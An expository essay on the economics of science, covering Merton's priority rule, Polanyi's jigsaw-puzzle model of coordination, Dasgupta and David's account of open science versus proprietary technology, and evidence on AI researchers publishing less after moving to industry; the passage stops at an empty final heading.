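# The priority rule, the economics of open science and AI research's move into industry

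## Why scientists race to be first: Merton and Polanyi

The priority rule is the convention that credit for a discovery goes to whoever makes it public first. A scientist who independently reaches the same result a month later usually gets little or no credit. The rule is part of open science, in which researchers disclose their findings and methods for anyone to check and use. Companies more often practise proprietary technology, keeping findings secret or protecting them by law so that they can profit from them. Later economists built on the accounts of open science by the American sociologist Robert K. Merton and the Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Both accounts are easier to understand once it is clear why an ordinary market handles knowledge badly.

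### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Finding out that a metal resists high heat may take years of tests, but telling someone takes a minute. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, the economist Arrow (1962) explained that when passing on a finding costs almost nothing, society does best if everyone who can use it gets it free. But then nobody recovers the cost of the tests. If the owner charges instead, some people who would have benefited go without, and the better the owner is at charging, the less the finding is used.

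Information is also hard to sell. Any buyer can copy it and pass it on, which ends the seller's monopoly. And a buyer cannot tell what it is worth until the seller reveals it, "but then he has in effect acquired it without cost", as Arrow put it. A cautious buyer judges it by what similar information has been worth in the past, and so pays too much for some findings and passes over others.

Patents only partly solve this problem. In Arrow's example of the heat-resistant metal, a complete system of property rights would require payment from everyone who uses the metal for its heat resistance. The next inventor, who reads about the result and tests chemically related metals, would also have to pay, as would everyone who benefits from what that inventor finds. No patent office could track all these payments. The problem is worst for basic research, whose whole output is used in other people's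 research, and Arrow expected private firms to underinvest there most of all.

Economists call something a public good when many people can use it at once without using it up, and when it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A published theorem is a public good. A rent is the profit someone earns from knowledge that others lack or may not use. People usually protect rents with secrecy or patents.

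Codified knowledge, such as a formula or a table of measurements, can be written down and sent. Tacit knowledge is harder to spread because it is skill that people pass on by working together. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, held that nobody can fully spell out the methods of scientific inquiry, so apprentices must learn them from a master, as they would an art. Tacit knowledge mostly leaves a laboratory when a person does, so Arrow's problem is most severe for codified knowledge, though Arrow also counted the movement of staff between firms among the ways information leaks.

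Arrow proposed that governments, or other bodies not governed by profit and loss, should fund research, as universities and private patrons already did. This does not explain why a salaried scientist would work hard and then give the result away. Arrow mentioned the importance of "nonpecuniary incentives" but did not elaborate. Merton had described the main one five years earlier.

### Recognition as property

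Merton (1942) started from four norms, or expectations that scientists hold one another to, which he set out in *The Normative Structure of Science*. Scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it (universalism), treat findings as common property (which he called "communism"), put the advance of knowledge before private gain (disinterestedness), and test every claim before accepting it (organised scepticism).

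In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*, his 1957 presidential address to the American Sociological Society, Merton discussed a fact that does not fit easily with this picture. Scientists have fought over who was first since modern science began, and the greatest have fought as hard as anyone. Merton thought that vanity could not fully explain these disputes, because friends, followers and even bystanders with nothing to gain often carried them on while the discoverers stayed out. People who are that indignant on someone else's behalf usually believe that somebody has broken a rule.

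In Merton's account, the priority rule follows from the purpose of science, which is to extend knowledge. Scientists therefore value originality above other virtues, and they learn from their colleagues' recognition that they have added something. Because findings are common property, scientists who publish cannot charge for their work, restrict its use or withdraw it. The only property they keep is recognition for having been first, so their colleagues see denying them that recognition as close to theft.

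One of Merton's cases was the dispute between Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz over the calculus. Newton was president of the Royal Society when it set up a committee to judge between them. He packed the committee, steered its work and wrote an anonymous preface to a later edition of its report. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, added less famous examples and offered a rule of thumb for finding them, which is that a biography that says its subject cared nothing for priority will probably describe a priority dispute some pages later. A biography of the American surgeon W. S. Halsted reports a colleague's praise for his indifference to priority. About twenty pages later, it includes a letter in which Halsted insists that he anticipated a rival's entire work on cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years.

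Merton attributed this to conflicting demands on scientists rather than to hypocrisy. Scientists are also expected to be humble and to stress how little they have done, so a scientist who has absorbed both demands will want the credit and be ashamed of wanting it. The customs of publication help to hide the conflict. In *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, Merton (1968) compared the 900-word article that announced the structure of DNA in 1953 with the 40,000-word memoir in which James Watson, one of the article's two authors, later described the race behind it. The article reports the result without mentioning the race.

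Rewarding scientists for coming first also does harm, and Merton called the stress on originality "pathogenic". Scientists grow secretive early in a project for fear that someone will overtake them, and they rush out unfinished papers to stake a claim. In the 1957 address he added fraud to the list, though he thought outright fabrication was rare and lesser misconduct, such as trimming awkward data or hinting that a rival had stolen an idea, was much more common. He regarded all of these as ordinary responses to a badly fitted institution, not as the vices of a few bad men. One piece of evidence was a survey in which eminent American scientists named rivalry as the most frequent spur to their work after curiosity. People schooled in modesty probably understate rivalry when asked.

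The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David later pointed out that Merton does not say how science itself would suffer if the credit went to the wrong person.

### Why someone else is usually close behind

The desire for recognition makes scientists race only if someone else might make the same discovery first. Merton's later work on multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same finding, explains why few scientists can rule that out.

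The idea that scientists often make the same discovery independently was old by Merton's time. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed some 150 cases in 1922, and Merton noted with amusement that writers from Macaulay to Einstein had reached the same idea, which made the theory of multiple discovery itself a multiple discovery. Multiple discoveries happen because a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. In a 1961 paper, quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton went further and proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". Discoveries made by only one scientist would then need a special explanation, which is often that a rival saw the published result and dropped the work.

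If Merton is right, delay is risky, and a rule that rewards only the first to publish gives even scientists who dislike haste a reason to hurry. Suppose that in any given month there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival publishes the result. A scientist who spends another year checking it has only a 54 per cent chance (0.95 to the power of 12) of still being first. Charles Darwin worked on natural selection for some twenty years without publishing the theory. In 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him a manuscript containing the same idea, and within weeks Darwin's friends had arranged for both men's work to be presented to a learned society. Darwin published the *Origin of Species* the following year.

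How well does the claim stand up? It is hard to refute, since a discovery that only one person made still counts as a multiple "in principle". Merton himself called it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis", in a passage that *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) reproduces. His own collection held only 264 cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tried to test the idea on a database of more than 40 million journal articles. They gave each paper a disruption score:

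D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A high score means later authors cite the paper but no longer cite the work it built on. When several high-scoring papers displace the same older paper, Li and colleagues treat them as versions of one breakthrough. For example, Alonzo Church's 1936 paper and Alan Turing's 1937 paper both built on Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper.

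Li and colleagues studied 12,564 influential and disruptive papers and found that breakthroughs do come in groups. But the sizes of the groups did not fit the model Merton had used, a Poisson distribution, which treats multiples as independent chance events and predicts that large groups will almost never occur. A few breakthroughs had far more discoverers than the model predicts, and Li and colleagues found the same long tail in Merton's own 264 cases.

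The method does not fully support the conclusion, because two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery. To show that disruptive papers address the same problem as the work they displace, Li and colleagues relied on field labels as broad as "molecular biology". They found that 62 per cent of pairs shared a label, against 1.5 per cent by chance. They also count the 1953 DNA papers of Watson and Francis Crick and of Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent, although Watson and Crick had drawn on Franklin's measurements. The study is therefore better evidence that scientists crowd onto the same problems than that every discovery would have been made anyway. Crowding is enough to make racing rational, and the long tail suggests that the pressure is fierce on a few problems and slight on many others.

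### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Polanyi, who had been professor of physical chemistry at Manchester, argued that scientists racing one another can avoid getting in each other's way without anyone directing them. He was writing against a movement in British science, strong from the late 1930s, that wanted to plan research for the public good.

Polanyi compared scientists with a group of women shelling peas to argue that scientists' work must already be coordinated. If each woman worked in a separate room, the group would shell as many peas as before, so their efforts were never coordinated. But if scientists were cut off from one another, each would use up the problems suggested by existing knowledge, and research would then stop.

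Polanyi illustrated how scientists coordinate their work by imagining a team that must finish a very large jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. The team does best when all the helpers work on one puzzle in sight of one another. Each time someone fits a piece, the others see which next step has become possible, and whoever is best placed takes it. Each helper needs to watch only one stretch of the edge and a handful of pieces. Dividing the pieces equally among helpers who work alone fails, because few of the pieces in any one pile fit together. Giving every helper a full duplicate set and combining the results at the end works a little better, but the team will hardly beat its best member working alone, since everyone repeats the same steps.

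Polanyi called this coordination by mutual adjustment, and he considered the market a special case of it. When the price of flour rises, a baker uses less of it without needing to know whose harvest failed. In science, published results play the role of prices. A chemist who reads that a reaction is possible changes his plans without being told to. Withholding results therefore deprives everyone else of the signal they use to decide what to do next.

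Polanyi saw that the parallel with markets is not exact. A price gives a trader both information and a reason to act on it, whereas a published result offers no reward to the reader who responds to it. Polanyi looked for the motive in professional standards. Scientists pick problems that their colleagues will judge plausible, important and original. Nobody can judge the whole of science, but each scientist can judge the fields next to their own, and these overlaps keep standards roughly the same from astronomy to medicine. Scientists also use these standards to decide which results to take seriously. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh published experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to give up improbably large energies to a metal wire. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments, but they did not believe the results and carried on as before. Polanyi thought they were right to do so.

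Polanyi argued that central direction would hold science back because the knowledge of what to try next is scattered among scientists. If they must wait for orders, they can do no more than the person giving the orders can think of. Nor can a director aim research at useful results, since nobody can foresee the uses. In January 1945 Polanyi and Bertrand Russell were asked on the *Brains Trust*, a BBC panel programme, what technical uses relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The atomic bomb followed within months. This is an odd example for his argument, because the bomb came out of one of the most centrally directed projects in history. He did allow that scientists may use their talents to serve the public in an emergency, and he excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument. It applies to choosing problems in basic science, and is much weaker against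 organising people around a goal that is already known.

A serious objection is that mutual adjustment leaves some gaps unfilled while too many people reach for the same piece. The physicist Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, signed a 1945 memorandum making a version of this objection. It came from the committee that distributed state money to British universities, and it warned that appointments followed fashion and important subjects were neglected. Merton's findings strengthen the objection. Polanyi's helpers work in full view, but scientists in a race hide their work until it is finished, so six laboratories can be trying to fill the same gap without knowing it until one of them publishes.

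Polanyi replied that when the Royal Society then asked its committees to list neglected subjects, the lists were vague and the universities ignored them. Manchester, meanwhile, had covered one rare branch of physics after another simply by hiring the best physicist it could get. This is one episode, told by a man who had opposed the scheme from the start. It shows that these committees did poorly, but not that no committee could do better.

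Merton has a better reply. We know who solved a problem but seldom how many others tried and failed, so a funder who pays for only one attempt to be efficient may end up with no solution. Discoveries also go unnoticed, and a finding is more likely to be heard and believed if several people announce it. Merton admitted that he could not say how much duplication is best. His reply shows that not all duplication is waste, but it does not show that scientists left to themselves will arrive at the right amount. Polanyi's claim that free choice is the most efficient arrangement possible depends on their doing so.

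Merton explains what motivates individual scientists, while Polanyi explains how their separate efforts fit together. Polanyi compares scientists to helpers working on a jigsaw puzzle, who show each other their pieces because that is how people do a puzzle together. Merton gives scientists a reason to share their findings, which is that they get no credit for a finding until others have seen it. The same incentive leads them to withhold a finding until they are sure it is right.

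## How the priority rule pays for disclosure: Dasgupta and David

Dasgupta and David filled the gap they saw in Merton's account by treating the priority rule as a way of paying scientists. In their account, the rule solves two problems for research funders by getting work from scientists whom nobody can supervise and by getting them to disclose their results.

### What researchers do with a finding

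Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, distinguished science from technology by what researchers do with their findings. In "Science", by which they meant open science, researchers hurry to disclose findings, while in "Technology", or proprietary technology, they keep them for profit. Dasgupta and David found fault with each of the usual criteria, which were how general the knowledge is, how practical it is and who pays for the work. The paper became a book chapter in 1987, and Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a New Economics of Science*, built a fuller theory on the same distinction.

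Two years later, in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*, Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) counted secret military laboratories as technology, although taxpayers fund them and their staff may do the same physics as a university department. By the same test, a company laboratory that publishes a method in full is doing open science, at least for that piece of work. They also applied the test to the logicians of medieval India, who lived off landowning patrons and pupils and so guarded their systems of reasoning, some of which died with them. They give no source for this history, but it shows that by technology they mean a way of earning a living from knowledge, which need not involve machines.

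The two systems also have different goals. Open science aims to add to the stock of knowledge, while proprietary technology aims to collect rents from it. Disclosure helps the stock grow because findings reach people with skills or equipment the discoverer lacks, and other scientists can catch errors. But for someone collecting rents, disclosure mostly creates competitors. Barba Navaretti and colleagues admit that this distinction is a caricature, but think it is still useful.

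### Paying people nobody can supervise

A university can see whether a physicist turns up at the laboratory and gives lectures, but little else, as David (2003) points out in *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"*. A year without results may mean the physicist was idle, or that the problem was hard and the luck was bad. Economists call this moral hazard, the risk that someone slacks because the person paying cannot observe their effort. If the university paid for effort, everyone would claim to have worked hard, and it could not prove anyone wrong. So it pays for results, which other scientists can check. Barba Navaretti and colleagues suggest this is one reason a scientist who fails at a very hard problem gets sympathy but no admiration.

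The first scientist to publish a finding takes nearly all the credit, partly because a second prize would reward copying. Once the winner has published, a rival can read the paper and claim to have been a week away from the same result, and nobody can easily tell an honest runner-up from a copyist. A tennis tournament can pay the losing finalist because everyone watched that player reach the final. David's separate reason is that a second paper reporting the same finding adds little except some confidence that the first was right, whereas a mine owner pays about as much for the second ton of coal as for the first.

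Scientists get no credit for a result until others have seen it, so the reward that motivates their research also gives them a reason to publish. They still withhold partial results that might help a rival win a larger reward. David adds that the rule influences which problems scientists choose, because the colleagues who judge a finding value it most when it helps their own research.

If scientists were paid only in prizes, someone who came second in every race would earn nothing, and few people without private money would take the job. Scientists could not easily borrow to cover years without a prize, since a lender cannot observe their effort any better than a university can. Employers therefore add a fixed wage. In universities it pays for teaching, which is easy to observe, and Arrow had called the fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident". Scientists also receive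 promotions, grants and awards for priority.

The priority disputes Merton studied make sense in this light. Society benefits from a discovery whoever makes it, but scientists who expect the credit to go to the wrong person have less reason to work hard or publish. The whole scheme therefore depends on scientists trusting the rule, and protecting that trust is worth some disputes.

### Patents and secrecy

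A company cannot pay its shareholders with scientific credit. It can keep a finding secret, but secrecy, unlike a patent, gives no protection if a rival later makes the same discovery. Patents, like the priority rule, encourage disclosure by rewarding whoever discloses first. Under the priority rule, anyone may use the finding for free, but patent holders earn their money by restricting its use, which causes the loss to society that Arrow described.

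Patents also give useful information to rivals. Once rivals know that a problem has a solution, they put more people on it and may find another route. But a patent can serve as an advertisement. The inventor publishes enough to show that the know-how exists, then sells the tacit part that the application leaves out.

Barba Navaretti and colleagues illustrate the conflict with the transistor, which John Bardeen and Walter Brattain invented in late December 1947 at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm. Historians have estimated that perhaps twenty-five organisations could have built a transistor after merely learning that it was possible. Bardeen and Brattain had an interest in publishing in the *Physical Review* to secure their priority, but the company wanted time to understand the device well enough to patent it. It filed its first application in February 1948 and kept the invention secret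 for some seven months, until just before the paper came out.

A simple calculation, offered purely as an illustration, shows why the two sides wanted different things. Suppose that the credit for a discovery is worth C, that keeping it secret for another month earns R, and that a rival publishes first during that month with probability h. Publishing now brings C. Waiting brings R, plus C if no rival appears, which is R + (1 − h)C on average. Publishing now is better when

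hC > R

Suppose C is 100 and h is 0.1. A researcher publishes at once if a month of secrecy is worth less than 10. A firm that earns 50 a month from the secret waits unless h exceeds 0.5. If the firm values the credit at less than 50, it waits even when it is certain that a rival will publish. With a patent, the firm can publish and still collect some of R.

### Too many people on the same problem

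A rule that gives the winner everything also affects how many teams enter a race. If one team has a 50 per cent chance of solving a problem and a second team joins with an independent 50 per cent chance, both fail a quarter of the time. Society's chance of getting a solution therefore rises from 50 to 75 per cent, a gain of 25 points. The second team is the only one to succeed 25 per cent of the time. Both succeed another 25 per cent of the time, and the second team is first in half of those cases, so it expects 37.5 per cent of the prize. That is 12.5 points more than it adds to society's chance of a solution, and the difference comes out of the first team's expected winnings.

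Suppose the solution is worth 100 to society, the prize is also 100, and entering costs 30. The second team joins because it expects to come out 7.5 ahead, but society spends 30 on an improvement worth 25. A race can therefore draw too many entrants. If the prize were about 67, the second team's expected winnings would be 25, the same as the value its entry adds. With a smaller prize, it would sometimes stay out even when its entry would benefit society. Most scientists collect much less than their discoveries are worth, so we can't tell from this example whether too many entrants or too few is the more common problem.

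Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, asked whether rival teams choose sufficiently different approaches, leaving aside the number of teams. In their model, two teams each choose a project, represented as a point on a line. The closer the two projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects near the ends of the line cost more. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, and the team that produced it takes the whole prize. Dasgupta and Maskin proved that under these conditions the teams choose projects that are too similar.

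The two teams in the illustration show why. If both use the same method, they succeed together half the time, and each expects 25 per cent of the prize. If one switches to an independent method, society's chance of a solution rises by 25 points. But the switching team's expected share rises only from 25 to 37.5 per cent, because half of the gain goes to its rival. If switching costs 20, the team will not switch, although society would be 5 better off if it did.

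Dasgupta and Maskin also found that racing teams spend too much on getting ahead and, in many cases, take too many risks. They concluded that academics "work on projects which are far too similar", but they deduced this from their model and had no data on what academics work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) compares problems instead of approaches and reaches a related result. In its model, competition puts too many resources into the most rewarding problems, which researchers then tackle too soon. The crowding that Li and colleagues found around a few breakthroughs fits both models.

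The philosopher Michael Strevens defended the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). He treats any system of scientific rewards as a way to divide resources among research programmes, and argues that the priority rule does this especially well where a second success adds little to the first. Dasgupta and Maskin start from the same premise but judge the rule less favourably, partly because they compare the race with the choices of an ideal planner, who knows the odds of every project in advance. No real funder knows this, so the rule can allocate resources less well than that planner would and still do better than other ways of rewarding scientists.

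### How much the losers lose

In Dasgupta and Maskin's main model, the loser gets nothing. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what losers get in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that keeps it confidential until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months after the upload. If two teams uploaded the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public, each must have finished without seeing the other's result. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017.

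In one of them, a team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before its rivals at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure a week before Leiden did and made it public two months earlier. Irvine's paper, published in *Science*, received 52 citations in five years, compared with 39 for Leiden's in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*.

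On average, scooped papers received 21 per cent fewer citations and were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. The loser still received 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations. Editors' decisions explained most of the citation gap, which shrank to 4 per cent once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal in which each paper appeared. Reputation also mattered. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 per cent of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent.

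These figures weaken the assumption that the winner takes all more than they weaken the reasoning behind it. Dasgupta and David expected losers to go unrewarded because they could not prove that they had not copied. In structural biology they can, because the archive records the date of every upload. Credit may be shared much less evenly in fields without such records, or in fields such as pure mathematics, where a second proof of the same result confirms less than a second experiment does. The figures also cover only teams that had already finished their work.

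Scientists decide how fast to work based on what they expect to lose by being scooped, and Hill and Stein found that they overestimate it. The 822 structural biologists they surveyed put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when it was actually 3 per cent. The biologists also expected a scooped paper to lose 59 per cent of its citations, compared with an actual loss of 21 per cent. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of about 16 per cent of citations by the biologists' estimates and 0.6 per cent in the data. Much of the pressure to publish first may therefore come from overestimating the risk. In the first illustration, a researcher who stands to lose only 21 per cent of C would publish at once only if the value of a month's delay were below 2.1, instead of 10.

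The pressure does harm, whether or not it is justified. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, modelled scientists who weigh the benefit of improving a paper against the risk that someone else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so the model predicts that scientists will rush those projects. In the protein data, scientists did rush the most promising structures, which were of lower quality. Stein (2021), in a doctoral thesis, reported that the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depend less on publication and priority. This is good evidence that the race causes the rushing, rather than some difficulty peculiar to important proteins. Azoulay (2024), in *Open Science as an Economic Institution*, a lecture to economists, said that the loss of quality is large enough to make the structures less useful for developing drugs.

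### Why a society might want both systems

Keeping some technology proprietary can be useful even though disclosure lets more people use a finding. Barba Navaretti and colleagues argue that two systems with different goals will try a wider range of projects than one, which matters if rivals within each system tend to copy one another's approach. Some findings are also easier to keep to oneself than others. The discoverer of a general principle can seldom charge for it and so loses little by publishing, whereas the owner of a manufacturing process can lose a great deal and won't be persuaded to disclose it. Finally, very risky research requires something close to fixed pay, which open science offers, while safer work can go to people who take most of the profit or loss themselves.

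David adds that open science makes company research more profitable. Company researchers learn from published science which ideas are worth pursuing and, equally useful, which are not. For example, sensible investors know not to fund a perpetual motion machine. David quotes the historian of science Gerald Holton, who remarked that if the law required photoelectric devices to carry a label of origin, every one would cite Einstein's 1905 paper. Universities also train the people companies hire, who bring tacit knowledge with them. Companies pay for some open research, partly to attract such recruits. Like Arrow, David expected them to pay for too little of it, and he thought they would cut it when commercial pressure rose.

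Dasgupta and David ended the 1994 paper with four conclusions. They argued that the institutions of open science cannot allocate research effort perfectly but serve the long-run growth of knowledge well, within whatever budget society gives them. The work on races supports the claim that allocation is imperfect. The claim about long-run growth is harder to test, since no large scientific community works without the priority rule. Dasgupta and David also concluded that these institutions are quite unsuited to getting the most profit out of existing knowledge. Creating separate institutions for that purpose does nothing to pay for open science, which still needs adequate public money. Finally, they concluded that running the two systems side by side benefits the researchers in both and society as a whole.

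Dasgupta and David's last conclusion was that open science is more fragile than people usually suppose. Its machinery is intricate and in places crude, few people understand it, and a fall in funding could do more damage than anyone expects. The incentive argument supports public funding but doesn't show how large a cut the system could survive, so this conclusion is more a warning than a finding. They addressed it to governments that might experiment with science in the hope of faster growth or greater military security. According to AcaWiki's summary of the paper, they worried even about minor changes, such as training fewer doctoral students or pressing universities to transfer more of their work to industry.

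## What AI researchers publish after they move to industry

Many AI researchers have left universities for industry, mostly without the government pressure that worried Dasgupta and David. Those who move publish much less, although they can remain part of open science by continuing to publish.

### Freedom or higher pay

Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2005), in *Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation*, modelled the choice between universities and companies as employers of scientists. They assumed that the law fully protects every idea, which removes Arrow's reason for funding universities, and asked whether universities would still be useful. In their model, a university is an employer that has committed itself to letting scientists choose their own problems and methods, while in a company the owner chooses. Scientists value the freedom to choose, so a company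 has to pay them more. The university can pay less, but its scientists may work on problems that interest them and have little economic value.

The better arrangement depends on how far the research is from a product. Aghion and colleagues imagine a drug that will be worth $10 billion if all ten stages of research succeed, and nothing otherwise. At the start, the chance that the last nine stages will succeed might be one in a thousand, so success in the first stage is worth only about $10 million. A company scientist costs $200,000 a year and an academic $100,000.

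Suppose the first stage in this example takes 60 scientists one year. A company would pay $12 million in wages and lose money even if success were certain. A university would pay $6 million and still come out ahead on average if scientists following their own interests cut the chance of success to 70 per cent. At the last stage, success is worth the full $10 billion, so each percentage point off the chance of success costs $100 million, and saving $6 million in wages hardly matters. It therefore makes sense to do early research in universities and late research in companies. For the stages in between, the best employer may be a company that leaves its scientists some freedom.

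The model depends on scientists accepting lower pay in return for freedom. Comparing average wages in universities and companies cannot show whether they do, because employers may offer the ablest people both more money and more freedom. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern avoided this problem by comparing the offers received by each of a group of biologists who had several at once. According to Aghion and colleagues, jobs that let scientists pursue their own research or encouraged them to publish paid substantially less, even among offers from companies alone. The result depended on comparing offers to the same person, as one would expect if abler scientists are offered both more pay and more freedom.

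Permission to publish is therefore partly a form of pay, which helps explain why companies allow it. If 100 researchers would each accept $30,000 a year less to be able to publish, the company saves $3 million a year and should let them publish as long as secrecy is worth less than that. Stern's result also means that scientific credit has value to a company in the earlier rule for publishing now or waiting, since employees who value credit will work for less.

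Stern studied biologists, but AI companies also recruited researchers by letting them publish. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that big technology companies spent a decade luring academics with higher pay and the promise that they could keep publishing. After the release of ChatGPT, the top AI companies began asking employees to keep their advances secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing. The wage argument predicts this change once secrecy is worth more to a company than what it saves on pay by allowing publication.

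### Fewer papers and more patents

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, by Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), has the most detailed evidence on AI researchers' careers. They linked publication records to the US Census Bureau's payroll data and followed 42,000 people who had published mostly in AI or closely related fields. Between 2001 and 2019, the share of them working in industry rose from 48 to 68 per cent. Industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27 to 32 per cent, while its share of AI patents rose from 86 to 95 per cent.

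Taken at face value, these shares imply that the average researcher in industry wrote about 40 per cent as many papers as the average academic in 2001, and 22 per cent as many in 2019. But Akcigit and colleagues classify people as AI researchers based on their publications, so someone who wrote two papers as a student and then became a software engineer is still in the sample. Part of the gap therefore comes from people who no longer do research. "Industry" also includes hospitals, because it covers every employer other than a university, college or similar school.

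Industry is more prominent at conferences, where computer scientists publish much of their best work. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) reports that more than 45 per cent of papers at AI conferences involve someone from industry, including papers written jointly with academics.

To estimate the effect of moving to industry, Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who left for industry between 2004 and 2018 with academics of the same age and field who moved between universities in the same year. This comparison helps because people who change jobs may differ from people who stay put. Before the move, the two groups' output followed similar trends. Three years afterwards, those who had gone to industry were writing about 65 per cent fewer papers a year than the comparison implied they otherwise would have. Their chance of publishing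 anything in a given year had fallen by 30 percentage points, or about a third, so most had not stopped publishing altogether.

They also obtained 530 per cent more patents. The percentage is so large partly because academics obtain few patents. The chance of obtaining at least one in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

Akcigit and colleagues interpret the change as a shift from open science to proprietary technology, and it is one by Dasgupta and David's test. But patents also disclose findings, so some of what these researchers no longer put in papers may still reach the public. A missing paper also doesn't prove that a company is hiding a finding, because the researcher may be managing a team or turning a known method into a product. Akcigit and colleagues have data on papers and patents, but not on findings that went into neither.

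The payroll data also end in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. If companies have grown more secretive since then, as Semafor reported, researchers who move now may cut back on publishing even more than those in the data did.

Between 2001 and 2021, the pay gap between AI researchers in industry and academia at the 99th percentile grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to roughly $1.5 million in 2015 dollars. Pay at that level rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia. For scientists in all fields, the same gap grew by 75 per cent. The figures leave out stock options that employees have not yet exercised.

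AI researchers who left for industry ended up earning 63 per cent more than those who moved between universities. Part of this gap may be the premium that Aghion and colleagues' model predicts for giving up freedom. But companies were also competing for scarce skills, and Akcigit and colleagues could not compare the job a person took with the offers they turned down, as Stern did.

Besides higher pay, industry offers researchers the huge datasets and specialised hardware that the most advanced AI research needs and few universities can afford. This weakens the case for universities in Aghion and colleagues' model, where wages are the main difference in cost. Saving $100,000 on a scientist's salary is little help to a university that cannot buy the computers the scientist needs. The model better fits work that needs little computing, such as much of AI theory.

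The timing of the moves also suggests that hardware and data mattered. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Transformers improve steadily as developers add data and computing power. After 2017, the share of academics under 40 who left each year for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent, while the share leaving for younger or smaller companies stayed at 2.6 per cent.

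### How companies use publications to hire

Companies need a way to tell which researchers are worth such salaries. Arrow's buyer could not judge a finding without seeing it, and an employer has a similar problem judging a researcher. Conferences help because referees assess each paper and the organisers publish the good ones under their authors' names.

Miserocchi and colleagues tested whether companies hire on this basis. Accepted authors might get better jobs simply because they are better researchers, so a plain comparison with rejected authors could not separate the effect of acceptance from that of ability. They used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading AI conferences, which makes its rejected papers and referees' scores public. They matched some 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020 to their online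 career profiles. They then gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones in referees' scores, age, education, past publications and past jobs.

The method works because luck plays a large part in acceptance. Whether a paper with middling scores is accepted can depend on the editor. In a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, a second editor rejected about 60 per cent of the papers that the first had accepted.

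Among authors who did not already work for one of six large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft), acceptance raised the chance of working for one a year later by 2.9 percentage points. Over the following two years, the effect grew to between 4.5 and 6.7 points. For students and postdoctoral researchers, it reached 9.4 points after three years. Even after weighting, the accepted papers had average scores 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale, so some of the effect may reflect better work that employers would have noticed anyway.

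Among students and postdoctoral researchers, acceptance gave men a lasting advantage in getting jobs at the six companies, while it raised women's chances of getting a tenure-track post, a university job that can become permanent, by about 7 percentage points within a year or two.

The companies go to conferences to recruit. ICLR sponsors pay $5,000 to $100,000 for exposure, including a booth, and often hold recruiting events at the conference. Google, Amazon and Facebook sponsored it every year from 2017 to 2025. For a company that pays its best researchers more than a million dollars a year, this is a cheap way to meet people whose ability others have already checked.

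Once hired, these people publish less. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined the six companies with those who took tenure-track posts, using their wider sample of 150,000 computer scientists. Five years after the move, the company researchers were publishing 46 per cent fewer AI papers, 65 per cent fewer other computer science papers and 57 per cent fewer papers overall, relative to the new academics. The overall fall is close to the 65 per cent that Akcigit and colleagues found, although they used different records, counted moves to any company and followed people for three years instead of five.

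The companies find researchers through their open publications and then hire them into jobs where they publish less. In Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle, this would be like seeing who fits the most pieces and then hiring those people to work in another room. The companies do not pay for most of the training or refereeing that the system depends on. They do give students an extra reason to publish, since a paper can now lead to a company salary as well as scientific credit. Some student papers might not exist without the prospect of those jobs.

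An employer can also lose staff because of this signal. When researchers at companies outside the six published an AI paper, they were 1.5 percentage points more likely to move to one of the six the following year, about double the usual rate. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a smaller company makes its researchers more visible to richer rivals when it lets them publish. That gives it a reason to restrict publication even when keeping the findings secret would be worth little.

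Young researchers with strong records are the most likely to leave universities. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* cites a 2025 paper based on nearly seven million publications. In that paper's model, researchers about five years into their careers and among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than those ten years in with average citations. This compares two extremes, so it is weak evidence about the typical researcher. It is consistent with the ICLR results, in which publishing early mattered most.

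### How many papers are missing?

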